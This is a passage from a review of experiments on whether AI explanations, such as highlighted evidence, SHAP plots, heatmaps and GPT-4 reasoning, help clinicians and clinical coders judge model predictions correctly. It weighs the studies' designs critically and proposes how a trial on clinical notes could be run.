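MSMN's codes alone improved novices' accuracy by only about 2% and made almost no difference to intermediate coders. Showing coders the evidence therefore seems to help, but the two systems also suggested different codes, so some of the coders' improvement may have come from better suggestions. In a separate test in which both systems were given the same selected evidence, MKE-Coder was right 74.3% of the time and MSMN 68.5%. A fairer comparison would show coders MKE-Coder's suggestions without the evidence, and would use more than two coders at each level.

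The intermediate coders judged that almost half of the evidence sets fully supported the suggested code, while 3.84% failed to support it. You et al. define full support as enough for a coder to trust the code and skip the rest of the record. Skipping the rest probably explains much of the time saved, but it is risky because the sentences chosen to support a code won't include any that rule it out or that describe a diagnosis the system missed.

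The coders also said that seeing the evidence made them more tolerant of the system's mistakes, because they could understand how the mistakes arose. This makes the system more acceptable to them, but it is harmless only if they still correct the mistakes.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in a Taiwanese hospital, where ten certified coders coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, either manually or with one of three models. One model, HAN, highlighted key terms for its codes. All three models saved time over manual coding, but HAN saved the least, and coders were less likely to rate it favourably than BioMistral, the most accurate model.

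This is weak evidence against highlighting, because HAN was a much worse model. Its F1 score on the trial's summaries was 0.22, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and 0.75 for BioMistral. Highlights can't help a coder much if most of the suggested codes are wrong. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time although BioMistral was more accurate and better liked, so neither speed nor satisfaction can be used to measure accuracy.

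The time savings may also be overestimated. The ten coders completed 37% of summaries with AI help in October and 91% in December. Manual coding therefore took place mostly in the early weeks, and growing practice or a changing mix of patients could explain part of the difference in coding time.

Code suggestions can save time even when the tool doesn't explain them. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 notes coded by 15 health workers in Norway and Sweden. For half of their notes, each worker used a tool that suggested five to seven codes. On notes averaging 307 words, the tool cut the median coding time by 123 seconds, or 46%. On notes averaging 166 words, the saving was 11 seconds and could have been due to chance.

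Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on the longer notes and from 60% to 70% on the shorter ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 75 notes per condition at each length, the trial was too small to detect even a ten-point improvement reliably. It also does not show whether highlights would have helped further. Researchers testing highlights need to compare them with suggestions alone, since the suggestions may already provide most of the time savings.

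Kim and colleagues only asked six professional coders to rate how informative each highlighted passage was. Those ratings measure plausibility and can't show whether the passages would make coding faster or more accurate.

### SHAP and LIME with tables of measurements

Experiments with tabular data include LIME and SHAP, but many measure acceptance and not accuracy. In a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues, described by Gambetti and colleagues, 63 surgeons and physicians used a model that predicted how much blood a chest-surgery patient would need. They saw the result alone, with a SHAP plot, or with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Showing the plot and the clinical explanation together produced significantly more trust, satisfaction and acceptance than the other two formats.

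This suggests that clinicians respond better to SHAP when someone translates it into clinical terms. But no group saw the clinical explanation without the SHAP plot, so the plot may have contributed nothing to the effect. Greater acceptance also isn't necessarily an improvement, because patients could be worse off if the clinical explanation made clinicians equally willing to accept a bad blood order.

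Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using a sepsis treatment recommender with SHAP explanations. According to Gambetti and colleagues, the explanations made the recommendations seem more useful, and the clinicians responded in four ways: some ignored the advice, some relied on it, some considered it alongside their own assessment, and some adopted only parts of it.

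It may be sensible for doctors to follow only part of a model's recommendation, but this complicates the evaluation. Suppose a model recommends less fluid and more of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a doctor accepts only the reduction in fluid. The patient then receives a treatment that neither the model nor the doctor would have chosen alone. Testing the model's complete recommendations can't show whether that treatment is safe.

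Two smaller findings from the same survey support the same conclusion. In a cardiology study by Matthiesen and colleagues (2021), LIME explanations of a patient's risk of ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm, increased clinicians' confidence but didn't change their decisions. Gombolay and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of explanation for a neurology decision tool and found that clinicians who found the explanations easier to understand tended to perform worse. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to choose explanations by how clinicians rate them.

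### Images and short case descriptions

Two studies of medical images measured accuracy under all three conditions. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, with heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model as explanations. In the other, by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations in that study compared parts of each image with images from the model's training data.

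| Task | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, share read correctly | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal ultrasound, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In both studies, the prediction brought a significant improvement and the explanation did not. The explanation always came last, so practice could account for some of its small apparent benefit. But a study with ten participants could easily miss a modest real effect.

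Participants in the ultrasound study also differed more than the averages suggest. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%, and some participants became less accurate. Those who called the explanations helpful were generally the ones whose estimates improved, which suggests self-reports are sometimes informative. But Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work that found no such link, and they could not use age, experience or attitudes to AI to predict who would benefit.

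With explanations, participants in that study under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better, on average, to adopt its estimates. The task was unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, but the result shows that explanations can also fail to convince clinicians of a good prediction.

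#### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer to clinical text. They recruited 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists worked alone or saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

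| GPT-4's output | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to its top diagnosis.

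Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. That is true compared with the ranked list, but their figures don't show it compared with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis.

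Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for its plain answers. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so one extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points gained. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the three outputs were all right or all wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the output was correct, the reasoning still had an advantage, so a real but smaller benefit is plausible.

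The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). They may have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning behind it. They found the three kinds of output about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

#### Explanations that revealed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence that explanations can fail to expose errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they deliberately biased some of their models. According to a summary with the same title on the US patient-safety site PSNet (2024), clinicians from hospitals in 13 states saw six AI predictions, which were randomly shown with or without explanations. The explanations were based on medical images.

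Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that, compared with working alone, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. They were 11.3 points less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce this loss of accuracy.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations in this case highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is the visual equivalent of highlighting the row of asterisks in a note. The explanations made the model's fault visible, but they didn't protect clinicians from being misled by it.

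Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues, in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

### Why a wrong prediction can survive its explanation

An unfaithful explanation can hide the reason for an error, and even a faithful one may not reveal it. For example, if a classifier predicts a long recovery because it ignored "discharged to hospice" on the last page, that phrase may score near zero and not appear in a list of top words.

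Right and wrong predictions can also have identical explanations. "COPD" and "consolidation" might raise the estimated risk both for a patient who will die and for one who will recover. A doctor can see from these words why the estimate is high, but not whether her patient will die or recover.

A strange explanation can seem reasonable to someone who is looking for a reason. For example, a clinician might interpret low bone density as a sign of frailty and become more confident in the prediction. Clinicians can't interpret a row of asterisks this way, so they might reject it more quickly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

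Clinicians' trust is also a poor safeguard. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations of a model that classified images of skin lesions raised clinicians' trust by 17.5%. Their average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the model's diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. But it was almost the same whether the model's confidence was high (6.95) or low (6.96), even though the display showed that confidence. Clinicians who find an explanation convincing may therefore not check a prediction more carefully when the model's confidence is low.

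How easily a clinician can check the answer probably matters more than how well she understands the model. A coder who sees the sentence "type 2 diabetes, on metformin" can confirm the diabetes code in seconds. A doctor who sees the same sentence highlighted beside a 30% risk of death can confirm that the patient has diabetes, but not that the risk is 30%. Showing the supporting text could therefore help coders even if it does not help doctors who use risk scores.

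### Whether training or a better display could help

These experiments tested particular displays, often on people who had never used them before, so other displays or more experienced users might produce different results. The radiologists followed far more wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of five options than when it gave a single answer, so presentation matters. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list creates an illusion of completeness, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. They also suggest that training might reduce such errors, but they did not test this.

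Some evidence suggests that explanations can protect people from a bad model. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ellenrieder and colleagues in which radiologists worked with models that highlighted suspicious parts of an image. Radiologists learned false lessons from a poor model without explanations, and explanations reduced this effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, cites one in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians in that study were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when they had explanations.

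These results show that explanations can help with wrong predictions. But three of the 11 studies in the same review in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, both of which are common in hospitals.

An explanation like the one in the blood-ordering study might show clinicians that the estimate depends on a hospital template and deserves little weight, or it might make the same fault seem medically sensible. A good explanation should reduce clinicians' agreement with wrong predictions more than their agreement with right ones, and researchers can measure both.

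Training should also be judged by its effect on decisions, because a course that teaches clinicians to read a SHAP plot may improve their understanding without improving their decisions. Practising on cases in which the model fails, with feedback, seems more promising because it teaches clinicians when to doubt a prediction. None of the experiments described here compared trained clinicians with untrained ones.

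### What carries over to clinical notes

The findings about people probably carry over best to clinical text. Doctors reading notes have the same reasons to accept a confident prediction as doctors reading scans, including limited time and doubt about their own judgement. Agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy for other data, so it is probably not one for text either.

The size and even the direction of an explanation's effect are much less certain. Clinicians could misread a list of words more often than a plot of measurements, for example if the list includes "pain" but omits the "no" before it. The experiments on tabular data can't show how much more often.

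Highlighted text also has an advantage over a heatmap, because a phrase has a meaning and the clinician can read the sentence around it. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model was sensitive to, but the clinician has to work out which feature mattered there. Highlighting whole sentences, which the psychosis specialists liked, could therefore help more than the image results suggest, at least when the sentence is enough to check the answer.

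The length of the text may matter most. The case descriptions that the radiologists read averaged 55 words, while discharge summaries can run to 1,800. Readers can find the important phrase in 55 words without highlights. In a long summary, highlights could save a doctor several minutes and remind her of a forgotten finding, but they could also lead her to skip the paragraph that contradicts the prediction. An experiment on notes would have to give clinicians the full text, record what they read and include cases in which the decisive fact is not highlighted.

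Such a study would also need roughly 900 decisions in each condition to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, and more if each clinician makes many of them. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about 90 of those 900 decisions involve a wrong prediction, too few to measure over-reliance precisely. Researchers could include extra cases that the model gets wrong, then adjust the overall result to match the model's real error rate.
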